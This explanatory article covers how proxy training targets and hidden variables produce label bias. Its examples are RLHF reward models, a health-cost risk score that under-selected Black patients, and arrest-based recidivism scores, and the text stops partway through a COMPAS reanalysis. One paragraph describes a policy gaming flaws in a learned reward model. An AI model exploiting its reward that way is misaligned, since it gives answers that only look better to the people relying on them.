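# Training objectives that are right on average but wrong for a group the system cannot see

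## How an objective can be right on average and wrong for a group

Machine-learning systems often learn from a recorded substitute for what their designers want. A substitute can work for most people and fail a group whose circumstances the data leave out. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that builds a chatbot for college applicants and asks its users which answers they find helpful. Most users come from high-income families and prefer answers about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This helps the majority slightly but does great harm to the applicants who rely on such advice to see how they can afford college.

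The intended goal is what the designers want the system to achieve, and the training target is the quantity the system learns to predict or maximise. The two differ wherever nobody has recorded the goal. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) consider predicting who has diabetes from survey data. The survey records diagnoses, not disease, so diagnosis serves as a proxy label, a recorded quantity used as the training target because the intended goal was not recorded. They assume that people without health insurance need worse symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them. If so, the label misses a larger share of cases among the uninsured than among the insured. Label bias is error of this kind, which differs systematically between groups.

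A hidden variable is a fact that affects the label, the feedback or the right answer but is not among the system's inputs. Insurance status is a hidden variable if the system does not receive it. An unseen group is made up of people who share a value of the hidden variable and for whom the objective is wrong. In the two examples, the unseen groups are the uninsured and the low-income applicants.

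*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) distinguishes three sources of label bias. A label may record something other than what was intended, such as health costs instead of health needs. It may measure the right thing, but less accurately for some people than for others. Or it may reflect the prejudices of the people who assigned it.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

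A chatbot's developers have no file of correct answers for it to predict, so they build a training target from human judgements. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose steps Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers that people have written. Then they ask annotators, the people who label data or compare answers, which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In one example from PRISM, a public dataset, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that officeholders change. The developers use thousands of such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the chatbot's policy, its rule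 for choosing an answer given a prompt, so that its answers score higher.

Human comparisons are still used to improve frontier models. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve its models.

The step from choices to scores usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer to a given prompt has an unobserved reward r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

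P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two options with equal reward scores each have an even chance of being chosen. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring option has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to a logistic regression on score differences. Adding 5 to every score would not change any probability, so comparisons can determine only the differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

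The score r(a) does not depend on who made the choice. If rich and poor applicants disagree about the Pell Grant, the formula still gives each answer one score and treats their disagreement as noise around it. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information hidden context, the preference-learning term for unseen variables that affect people's comparisons. Collecting choices from more people does not remove the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled comparisons yield a single score that depends on whom the developers sampled and on how the model and the loss function combine the answers, not a neutral "human preference".

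### The omitted-variable formula

The algebra of missing variables is much older than machine learning. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces it to a 1938 paper by Cochran, with a special case in Fisher's work of 1925, and econometricians know it as the omitted-variable formula. Suppose that an outcome depends on two quantities:

Y = βX + γZ + error

The error is uncorrelated with both X and Z. An analyst who has no record of Z fits a straight line to X alone and hopes that its slope is β. To find the slope that actually comes out, Cunningham writes Z itself as a line in X plus a remainder:

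Z = constant + δX + remainder, where δ = Cov(X, Z) / Var(X)

By construction the remainder is uncorrelated with X. Putting this expression in place of Z gives

Y = constant + (β + γδ)X + (γ × remainder + error)

Everything in the last bracket is uncorrelated with X, so the fitted slope approaches β + γδ as the dataset grows. The bias, γδ, is the missing variable's effect on the outcome (γ) multiplied by how much the missing variable changes with X (δ). If either factor is zero, the slope approaches the correct value, β. Otherwise, more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

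The same algebra covers a faulty label. Let the true outcome be Y = βX + error and the label be L = Y + γZ, where γZ is the label's mistake. Then L = βX + γZ + error, which is the equation above with L in place of Y, so regressing L on X again gives a slope of β + γδ. In the ordinary case, adding Z to the regression solves the problem, but with a faulty label it is not enough. Adding Z restores the coefficient on X, but the model also learns γ and includes the label's whole mistake in its predictions. Someone has to know that γZ is a mistake and remove it.

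Mikhaeil and colleagues work this out for linear regression with any number of inputs. When the label's error is uncorrelated with the inputs and with the true outcome, a regression fitted to the proxy recovers the right coefficients in expectation. When the label's error is correlated with the inputs, the model's prediction errors are too, so they are concentrated among people with particular characteristics. Average accuracy on the true outcome also falls, by at least an amount that grows with the square of the error in the coefficients.

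### One faulty label, three sets of inputs

A small numerical example shows how much depends on the inputs. Let N be a person's need for care, measured in points from the average, with a standard deviation of 2. Let G = 1 for members of a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and G = 0 for everyone else. The group has the same average need as everyone else. The label equals N when G = 0 and N − 2 when G = 1. Label and need have a covariance of 4 and the label has a variance of 4.36, so their correlation is about 0.96, which makes this an excellent label by the usual standards.

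(a) The inputs include need and group membership, so the model learns N − 2G. Two people with the same need receive scores 2 points apart, or one standard deviation, because only one of them belongs to the group.

(b) The inputs show need but carry no information about the group. The best available prediction is N − 0.2, since the label is 2 too low for a tenth of the people. Everyone's score falls by 0.2, so the ranking does not change. The slope stays at 1 because group and need are uncorrelated here, which makes δ zero. If members were instead 2 points needier on average than other people, with the overall spread unchanged, δ would be 0.18/4 = 0.045 and the slope would drop to 0.91. The neediest people's scores would then fall the most, whatever their group, but the line would still rank people by need.

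(c) The input record understates need in the same way as the label, as could happen if both came from clinics that group members find hard to reach. The model copies the record, predicts the label perfectly, and under-scores every member of the group by 2. Removing group membership from the inputs would not help, because the inputs never included it. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) explains that when group membership biases both the inputs and the label, a rule that maps the inputs to the label will produce biased decisions unless someone constrains it.

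| Version | Inputs | Prediction | Mean squared error against the label | Mean squared error against need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | N and G | N − 2G | 0 | 0.40 |
| (b) | N | N − 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| (c) | N − 2G | N − 2G | 0 | 0.40 |

Developers who have only the label can compute only the first of the two error columns, and that column ranks the versions backwards. The figure of 0.40 also looks small beside the variance of need, which is 4, because nine people in ten contribute nothing to it. Suppose that need follows a bell curve and a care programme admits everyone with a score of 2 or more. In versions (a) and (c), the programme admits about 16% of people outside the group and 2.3% of people inside it, although the two populations are equally needy.

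Most real inputs fall between (a) and (b), giving partial information about whether a person is in the group. When the label's error depends only on the group, a person's expected label is lower than their expected need by 2 times the probability, given the inputs, that they are a member. That probability is 1 or 0 in version (a) and 0.1 for everybody in version (b). *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reaches a similar result for models that score applicants, where the bias a model learns from its label depends on how much the label favours one group and how well the applicant's features predict group membership.

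Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, tested the idea on medical images. They first measured how well a classifier could tell a patient's group from the image alone, using AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member (0.5 is guessing). The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in one set of retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. They then relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained ten models on the corrupted labels and ten on the originals, and tested them all on clean labels. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the AUC was below 0.9. As the AUC rose further, the models became increasingly less accurate for the mislabelled group, while their accuracy for the other group was mostly unaffected.

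This is the move from (b) to (a). The experiment did not test the limits of the protection in (b), because the mislabelled images made up only a small part of each dataset. If there had been many, the shared error would have been large, and a fixed cut-off for calling a patient sick would have missed sick people in both groups.

### A wrong label, and one answer for everybody

In the worked example, γZ is an error in the label, which scores members of the group lower than other people who need the same care. In the Pell Grant example, there is no such error. The rich applicant who prefers another topic and the poor applicant who wants to hear about the grant both answer honestly. Here γZ is part of the right answer, which differs between the two applicants, but a system that cannot see Z has to give them both the same answer.

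*No Fair Lunch* (2023) makes nearly the same distinction for medical images. It uses the term "annotation disparities" for cases where people from different groups are diagnosed or labelled by different criteria, and "presentation disparities" for cases where the relation between the image and the correct answer varies between groups, for instance because of a biological difference. A dataset can contain both.

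The distinction matters because the two cases need opposite remedies. Where the right answer differs between groups, telling the system who is asking allows it to answer each person well. Where the label is wrong, the same step turns version (b) into version (a) and creates a gap. Hiding the group can instead remove information the system needs. Jones and Glocker examined methods that strip group information from a model's internal representation of an image. They proved that if the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, removing information the model would have used must reduce its accuracy. Stripping makes sense only where the training data contain a bias that the setting of interest lacks, and determining whether they do requires examining the label.

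### Why inputs and labels cannot settle the matter

If the data of version (c) also had a column for group membership, the analyst would find that members' records and labels are 2 points lower, on average, than other people's. This could happen because, as in the example, members need as much care as everyone else but both record and label understate their need. It could also happen because members really do need 2 points less care and every record is accurate. The averages, the correlations and the results of any test that uses only those columns would be the same in both cases. Adding 2 points to each member's score would correct an injustice in the first case but give members an undeserved advantage in the second.

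Jones and Glocker state that for any training dataset, someone can construct opposing causal accounts that fit the observations equally well but require different models. A regression that shows a gap, as in version (a), is only a clue, because an input that appears to measure need may mean different things in different groups.

Li and colleagues call a label biased when the probability that it matches the intended quantity differs between a group and everyone else. They conclude that nobody can establish label bias from data alone, because the data do not include the intended quantity. (Their formula compares how often labels are wrong but ignores the direction of the errors, so it would pass a label that wrongly calls 5% of one group healthy and 5% of the other sick.) *Don't Throw it Away!* counts a label as biased if it depends on the protected attribute at all. This test looks easier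 to apply, but it is safe only where the true outcome does not depend on the attribute, and that is in dispute. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) argues that some such assumption has to come from outside the data. One example, which it calls "what you see is what you get", is the assumption that recorded features essentially match the qualities behind them.

Calibration across groups, a familiar fairness check, has the same problem. A score is calibrated in this sense if people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. In version (c), the score is perfectly calibrated when the outcome is the label. It fails the check when the outcome is need, because group members are 2 points needier than other people with the same score. The developers may not have the data on need that would reveal this failure.

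*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates two tasks that developers often treat as one. The first is predicting the proxy from the inputs, which machine learning can do and which can be checked on held-out data. The second is linking the proxy to the intended goal. This requires what the paper calls a measurement model, which cannot be learned from past data because those data do not include the goal. The paper recommends a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which developers imagine a system that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask which worries remain. Version (c) is such a system, and it still fails in full because its failure does not come from errors in predicting the proxy.

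Progress then depends on outside information. Mikhaeil and colleagues used public-health research on diabetes prevalence to adjust predictions for people without insurance. When such knowledge is limited, they suggest varying the assumption to see how much the predictions change. Guerdan and colleagues suggest testing a model against other recorded outcomes that should reflect the same goal.

Some audits work from the training data alone. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) looks for places where a model's confident prediction differs from the outline an annotator drew around a lesion or a cell, and counts these differences by group. This can direct a reviewer to suspicious labels. The paper acknowledges that the counts may also reflect systematic errors in the model, and that for a set of skin images with only one outline each, gaps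 between lighter and darker skin cannot be attributed to label error.

### Noise, scarce examples and gaming

Label bias is easy to confuse with random label noise. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) suggests that label bias may have had less attention than it deserves because researchers often assume that a proxy differs from the true label only at random. Random error with an average of zero cancels out as the data grow. Biased and random errors can be the same size, but only biased errors can be predicted from the inputs. In version (b), a tenth of the labels are 2 points too low, as in version (a), but the ranking is unharmed because no input predicts which tenth. Techniques for learning from noisy labels usually rely on the errors being independent of the inputs, and Parikh and colleagues note that these techniques fail when the errors depend on the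 content of the image.

Another commonly suspected cause is a shortage of examples from the group, and the natural response is to collect more. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared this problem with biased labels on seven datasets. They either removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data or flipped the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, then measured the gap between groups in the share of positive cases the model found. On one set of chest X-rays, the gap between men and women began at 0.01. It rose to 0.06 when the training data contained no women, to 0.09 when 20% of the women's positive labels were flipped, and to 0.48 when all were.

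Removing the group presumably had so little effect because inputs and outcomes were related in much the same way in both groups, so a model could learn the relation from either. In census data on income, however, removing all the women from training raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as flipping a fifth of their favourable labels did. Flipping labels did the most damage where the inputs revealed the group. In employment records where the other features predicted ethnicity poorly, flipping every favourable label raised the gap only from 0.05 to 0.09.

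Ceccon and colleagues go further and suggest that, with even mildly biased labels, leaving a group out of training may be better for it than including it. Their results favor leaving the group out, but for most of the datasets the difference is smaller than its standard deviation. Li and colleagues make a narrower claim that is easier to accept. In their experiments, collecting more data with biased labels could make the bias worse, and looking for the disadvantaged group by its performance gap could identify the wrong one.

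Gaming is a separate problem, in which a policy finds answers that score well because of a flaw in the reward model, without being any better. Liu and colleagues describe the standard precaution, a penalty that grows as the policy's answers drift away from those of the original fine-tuned model. The penalty does little to protect the low-income applicant, because an answer about essays and deadlines is close to what the chatbot might have written anyway, and most of the people whose choices trained the reward model really did prefer it.

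## Health spending as a stand-in for health needs

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes for patients with complex health problems. These programmes give each patient a team of dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments, which should keep a condition such as diabetes from turning into an emergency. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

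The software took in each patient's insurance claims from the past year, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developers left race out. The software was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the current year. The hospital in the study automatically identified for enrolment everyone whose score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their primary-care doctors and asked the doctors to consider whether the programme would help.

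Cost was a common choice of target. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explained that spending is an efficient summary of a person's health needs, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Sicker patients usually cost more, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. But claims record only the care a patient received, not the appointment they could not get to or the symptom a doctor dismissed. Those missing facts are the hidden variables in this case, and they affected one racial group most.

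### One score, two outcomes

The study covered primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. All had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the public programme that mainly serves older people. Obermeyer and colleagues compared each year's scores with patients' spending that year, taken from insurance claims, and their illness that year, taken from medical records.

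They used calibration across groups as their test:

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

Here R is the score, W and B stand for White and Black patients, and E[Y | R, W] is the average of an outcome Y among White patients with score R. The test checks only the model's predictions if Y is the training target, but it also checks the label if Y is a better measure of the intended goal.

| Outcome in the year of the score | Score level | Black patients | White patients |
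|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | Median | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Medical spending | Top 5% | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score more or less passed the test for cost, since Black patients cost only 3% to 4% more than White patients at the two score levels shown. It failed the test for health, since Black patients at the automatic cut-off had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients at the same cut-off.

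A count of conditions may understate the gap, because doctors can record conditions only in patients they see, and the Black patients made fewer outpatient visits. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at blood tests and blood-pressure readings. Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients with the same score, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, they estimate that these gaps imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

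Simple averages of the scores would have hidden the problem. Black patients had 1.9 active conditions on average, against 1.2 for White patients, but the average Black patient scored only slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile rather than the 50th. Black patients also made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, compared with about 12% of the sample, so an auditor who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the software favoured them. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other forms of algorithmic bias. Here, a developer with only the claims data could have run the calibration test for cost and found little wrong.

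Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme without the gap to measure its effect on enrolment. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

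The second figure is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would do, because the swaps relied on conditions recorded in the same year that the score was supposed to predict, which no algorithm could have known in advance. The swaps also went in only one direction, so a very ill White patient below the cut-off never gained a place. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of its highest-risk group was Black.

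### Less spending on the same illness

Illness produces spending only if the patient gets care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

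A little algebra shows why accurate cost prediction had to produce a gap in health. Suppose that a year's cost is

C = a + bH − dG + other influences

where H is the number of chronic conditions, b is the cost of each one, and G is 1 for Black patients and 0 for White patients. The shortfall in spending on equally ill Black patients is d. Calibration for cost means that the two groups have the same average C at any given score. If the other influences also average out equally, then

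b × (average H of Black patients) − d = b × (average H of White patients)

So Black patients must have d/b more conditions, on average, than White patients with the same score, where d is the shortfall in spending and b is the cost each condition adds. If both were $1,800, the gap would be one condition. Real costs don't rise linearly with the number of conditions, but more accurate cost predictions would not close the gap under any similar relation.

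The software could reproduce the shortfall without knowing anyone's race, because the past year's claims already reflected it. A patient who saw few specialists last year would probably see few this year. This is close to version (c) of the earlier numerical example, where the inputs and the label understate need in the same way.

Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research to explain why spending was lower. Some explanations concern poverty. Even insured patients may lack transport, be unable to leave work or children, or not know when a symptom calls for a doctor. Others concern race more directly, including discrimination, doctors' beliefs about Black patients' tolerance of pain, and distrust of the medical system. In a trial in Oakland, other researchers randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, and significantly more patients took up recommended preventive care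 when the doctor was Black. The hospital's data could not show how much each cause contributed. Knowing this matters a great deal for improving care but much less for repairing the score, since cost understates need in every case.

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same pattern in a national survey. The top tenth of spenders included 10.7% of White people but only 7.1% of Black people. Within that group, average spending was similar ($34,700 for White people and $36,200 for Black people), but the Black people were considerably sicker.

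### Why adding race would not have repaired the score

The software did not receive race as an input, and adding it would have corrected little. A model uses an extra input to predict its label better, and here the label was cost, for which the original score was already nearly calibrated. Where a model without race overestimates Black patients' spending, adding race lowers their scores.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) reports this effect in an artificial dataset, released by Obermeyer and colleagues, that imitates the statistical patterns of the confidential records. The first model predicted cost without using race as an input. At the 55th percentile of its score, White patients cost more than Black patients, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race removed the difference in cost but widened the difference in chronic conditions.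 A developer who checked fairness only against cost would have preferred the second model, which was worse for Black patients.

A diagnosis can be a misleading label in the same way. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict from age, body mass index and race whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes. Blood tests showed that the model's risk estimates were too low for every racial group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) cites a playbook by Obermeyer and others for the point that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs.

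Race can still improve predictions when the label is sound. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, built diabetes models whose label combined doctors' diagnoses with blood tests. The model without race underestimated risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for White patients, and adding race made the estimates substantially more accurate. But the practical gain was small. The two models agreed on the screening recommendation for 94% of people, and including race improved the overall result by 0.2% on the review's simplified measure of costs and benefits.

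When a model is trained to predict cost, removing inputs can work better than adding them. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* compares two such models trained on the same artificial hospital data. One had 150 inputs, and the other had 128 because it excluded past spending and demographic information. The smaller model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients at every programme size. More generally, extra inputs can do harm when the label is biased. Removing inputs can therefore help somewhat when a health system has no label except cost.

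### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues had better labels. They trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. None of them used race as an input. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

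| Training target | Black share of the group | Share of everyone's total cost | Share of everyone's avoidable cost | Share of everyone's active conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Each model was reasonably good at finding the patients the other two were trained to find, so a check of overall accuracy would have given little reason to prefer one label. But the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled between the first row and the last. The figures for avoidable cost also weaken the financial case for the original target. The programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. When the target changed from total cost to chronic conditions, the selected group's share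 of avoidable cost fell only from 18.7% to 18.2%.

Doctors did not make up for the faulty score. Black patients were 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference not distinguishable from chance. If the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%. A doctor who considers only the patients flagged by the software also cannot help anyone whose score is too low to be flagged.

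After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the patients, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

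That is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap, because the teams changed nothing else. It is weaker evidence about how patients would fare, because the test used past records. The new label also included a measure of health, so some improvement on a measure of health was expected. The paper describes a plan to put better health measures into a future version of the product, but it reports no results from patients selected by a revised product.

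A developer can repair a label this way only with a better measure of the goal, and someone has to judge which measure is better. Mhasawade and colleagues note that their method for detecting a biased proxy needs at least one unbiased proxy for comparison. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* offers a statistic meant to guide that choice, based on how readily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the difference between Black and White patients was 0.47 when the label was total cost, and was indistinguishable from zero when the label was chronic conditions. This points to chronic conditions as the better label, in agreement with the hospital study. But a smaller difference between groups does not prove that a label is closer to need, since the groups' needs may really differ.

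### Need or benefit

A programme with limited places might do the most good by choosing the patients it can help most, who may not be the sickest. Selecting patients by their chronic conditions can miss them, as can selecting by cost. Suppose one patient would make 4 emergency visits in a year without the programme and 3.8 with it, while another would make 2 without it and 1 with it. The first patient has the greater need, but the programme would prevent five times as many visits for the second.

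A risk score estimates a person's outcome without the programme, whereas the programme's benefit is the difference between that outcome and the person's outcome with it. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume the people with the greatest needs will benefit most. If that is false, selecting people by even a perfect measure of need would pick the wrong people. Coots and colleagues argue more broadly that developers should judge medical algorithms by the benefits and harms of the decisions that follow.

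In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) tested the assumption that people at higher risk benefit more from help. They used data from five randomised trials, which covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches, and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk gained more on average, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained. To simulate a model that estimates benefit accurately, they let it see part of the outcomes in advance. Choosing people by estimated benefit did substantially better than choosing them by risk.

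Benefit is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a programme. Estimating it usually requires a randomised trial or strong assumptions about why some people joined and others did not. In most of the five trials, the available information was not enough to predict who would gain. None of the trials concerned care management, but a hospital with only claims and medical records would probably find this prediction at least as hard. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that past data cannot show whether the estimates were right.

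Some people would defend choosing by need even if benefit were easy to measure, because they think the worst-off have the strongest claim to help. Sharma and Wilder tried giving extra weight to people at high risk, and choosing by benefit still usually did better when the estimates were reliable. That is a reason to choose by benefit for policymakers who would accept less help for the worst-off in exchange for larger gains for others, but not for people who think the sickest should come first regardless.

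A model trained to predict benefit can also have label bias. Coots and colleagues discuss a model that selects people for lung-cancer screening by the years of life they are likely to gain. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and where people live. The model may therefore predict a smaller benefit for them partly because of those conditions.

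The objection does little to justify cost as the target. Total spending does not measure benefit either, and defending it as if it did would require evidence that Black patients gain less from the programme than healthier White patients with the same score. Avoidable cost is arguably closer to what the programme can change, and using it as the target raised the Black share from 14.1% to 21.0%. How far to go beyond that depends partly on whether the programme should prioritise need or benefit. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) proposes a compromise for programmes that have not decided, in which they maintain a chosen level of service to high-need people while collecting evidence about who benefits.

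### Practice and regulation since 2019

The study did not name the product, but New York's financial and health regulators soon identified it as Impact Pro in a letter to UnitedHealth Group. They told the company to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reported that the seller, Optum, was working with the researchers on a correction. Eight leading health insurers and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American. Milliman later used the study's definition of racial bias to examine its own risk scores.

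In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) prohibited discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the rule excludes tools for billing, administration and scheduling. A score that decides who gets extra nursing seems closer to patient care than to billing, but the National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* warns that many health-care tools fall outside the definition. It adds that much will depend on how hard regulators expect hospitals and insurers to look for discriminatory tools.

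Most of these organisations buy their software, and they may not know how it works. They can still run the calibration test without the vendor's code if they can match scores to patients' race and later health. Choosing a new label and retraining the model would usually require the vendor.

The federal position became less clear in 2026. HHS gave notice that a federal court had earlier struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity. PRIA's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule* reports that the other provisions remained in force. That year HHS also issued a separate rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains that the department will no longer use disparate impact to determine discrimination.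 A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group disproportionately, even if nobody intended it to. The standard is well suited to a cost score that excludes race, because the evidence against the score consists of unequal results. State regulators can still apply their own laws, and the New York letter had called the score's results unlawful "whether intentional or not".

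## Arrest records as a stand-in for crime

Courts in most American states use risk scores when deciding whether to release people before trial or how to sentence them. The scores are meant to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Since nobody has a record of every crime, developers train and test the scores on whether police arrest the person again.

People can easily treat the label, arrest, as if it were the goal. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial score based on nine facts about a defendant. *PSA Research Summary* (2021), by APPR, a group that promotes pretrial reform, lists community safety among the goals of pretrial release and explains safety as a low likelihood of rearrest. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) called one of the score's outcomes "new criminal activity", whereas APPR's *How the PSA Works*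 calls it "new criminal arrest". The second name describes the label accurately, but the law can require more than a measure of arrests. Los Angeles County (2021) quotes California's SB 36, which requires tests of how well a pretrial tool assesses the risk from "the commission of a new criminal offense".

If police never arrest anyone for a crime they did not commit, then

P(rearrest) = P(reoffending) × P(arrest if the person reoffends)

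A score trained on rearrest estimates a person's chance of offending multiplied by their chance of being caught if they do. The chance of being caught is the hidden variable. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys suggesting that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet police arrest Black people for drug offences more than twice as often.

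In the health-cost case, the hospital's own records of illness offered a better label, but no agency has such a record of crime. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in judicial decisions, points out that even researchers with full access to court and police files miss the many crimes that go unreported. Using convictions instead of arrests does not help much, since convictions usually follow an arrest.

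The errors can also reinforce themselves. If high scores lead to closer supervision, and closer supervision leads to more arrests, the next version of the score will be trained on those arrests. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to mitigate the risk of such feedback loops.

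### How much hidden crime would overturn a finding

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labelled a larger share of Black people than of White people high risk (a higher false positive rate). Among those who were rearrested, it had labelled a larger share of White people than of Black people low risk (a higher false negative rate). ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Critics replied that it was calibrated across groups, and later work proved that an imperfect score cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates when the groups' rearrest rates differ. Everyone in this dispute measured the score against rearrest.

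Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed the data to see what they would imply about reoffending. They made two assumptions, which they call implausible but convenient. The first is that there are no false arrests, so the label is wrong only for "hidden recidivists", people who reoffend without being arrested. The second is that all hidden recidivists are White, which amounts to studying how much more offending goes undetected among White defendants than among Black defendants. A supplement to the paper drops the second assumption.

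Let α be the share of White defendants who are hidden recidivists. Some of them, α₁, had high-risk labels, and the rest, α₀, had low-risk labels. Let TP and FP be the shares of White defendants who had high-risk labels and did or did not have a rearrest. Let FN and TN be the same shares for low-risk labels. The true rates are then

False positive rate = (FP − α₁) / (FP + TN − α)

False negative rate = (FN + α₀) / (FN + TP + α)

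Share of high-risk people who reoffend = (TP + α₁) / (TP + FP)

The arrest data count a hidden recidivist with a high-risk label as a false positive (FP), so correcting the data moves α₁ from FP to TP. They count one with a low-risk label as a true negative (TN), so the correction also moves α₀ from TN to FN. Nobody knows how α divides between α₁ and α₀, but the most extreme divisions give upper and lower bounds on each rate.

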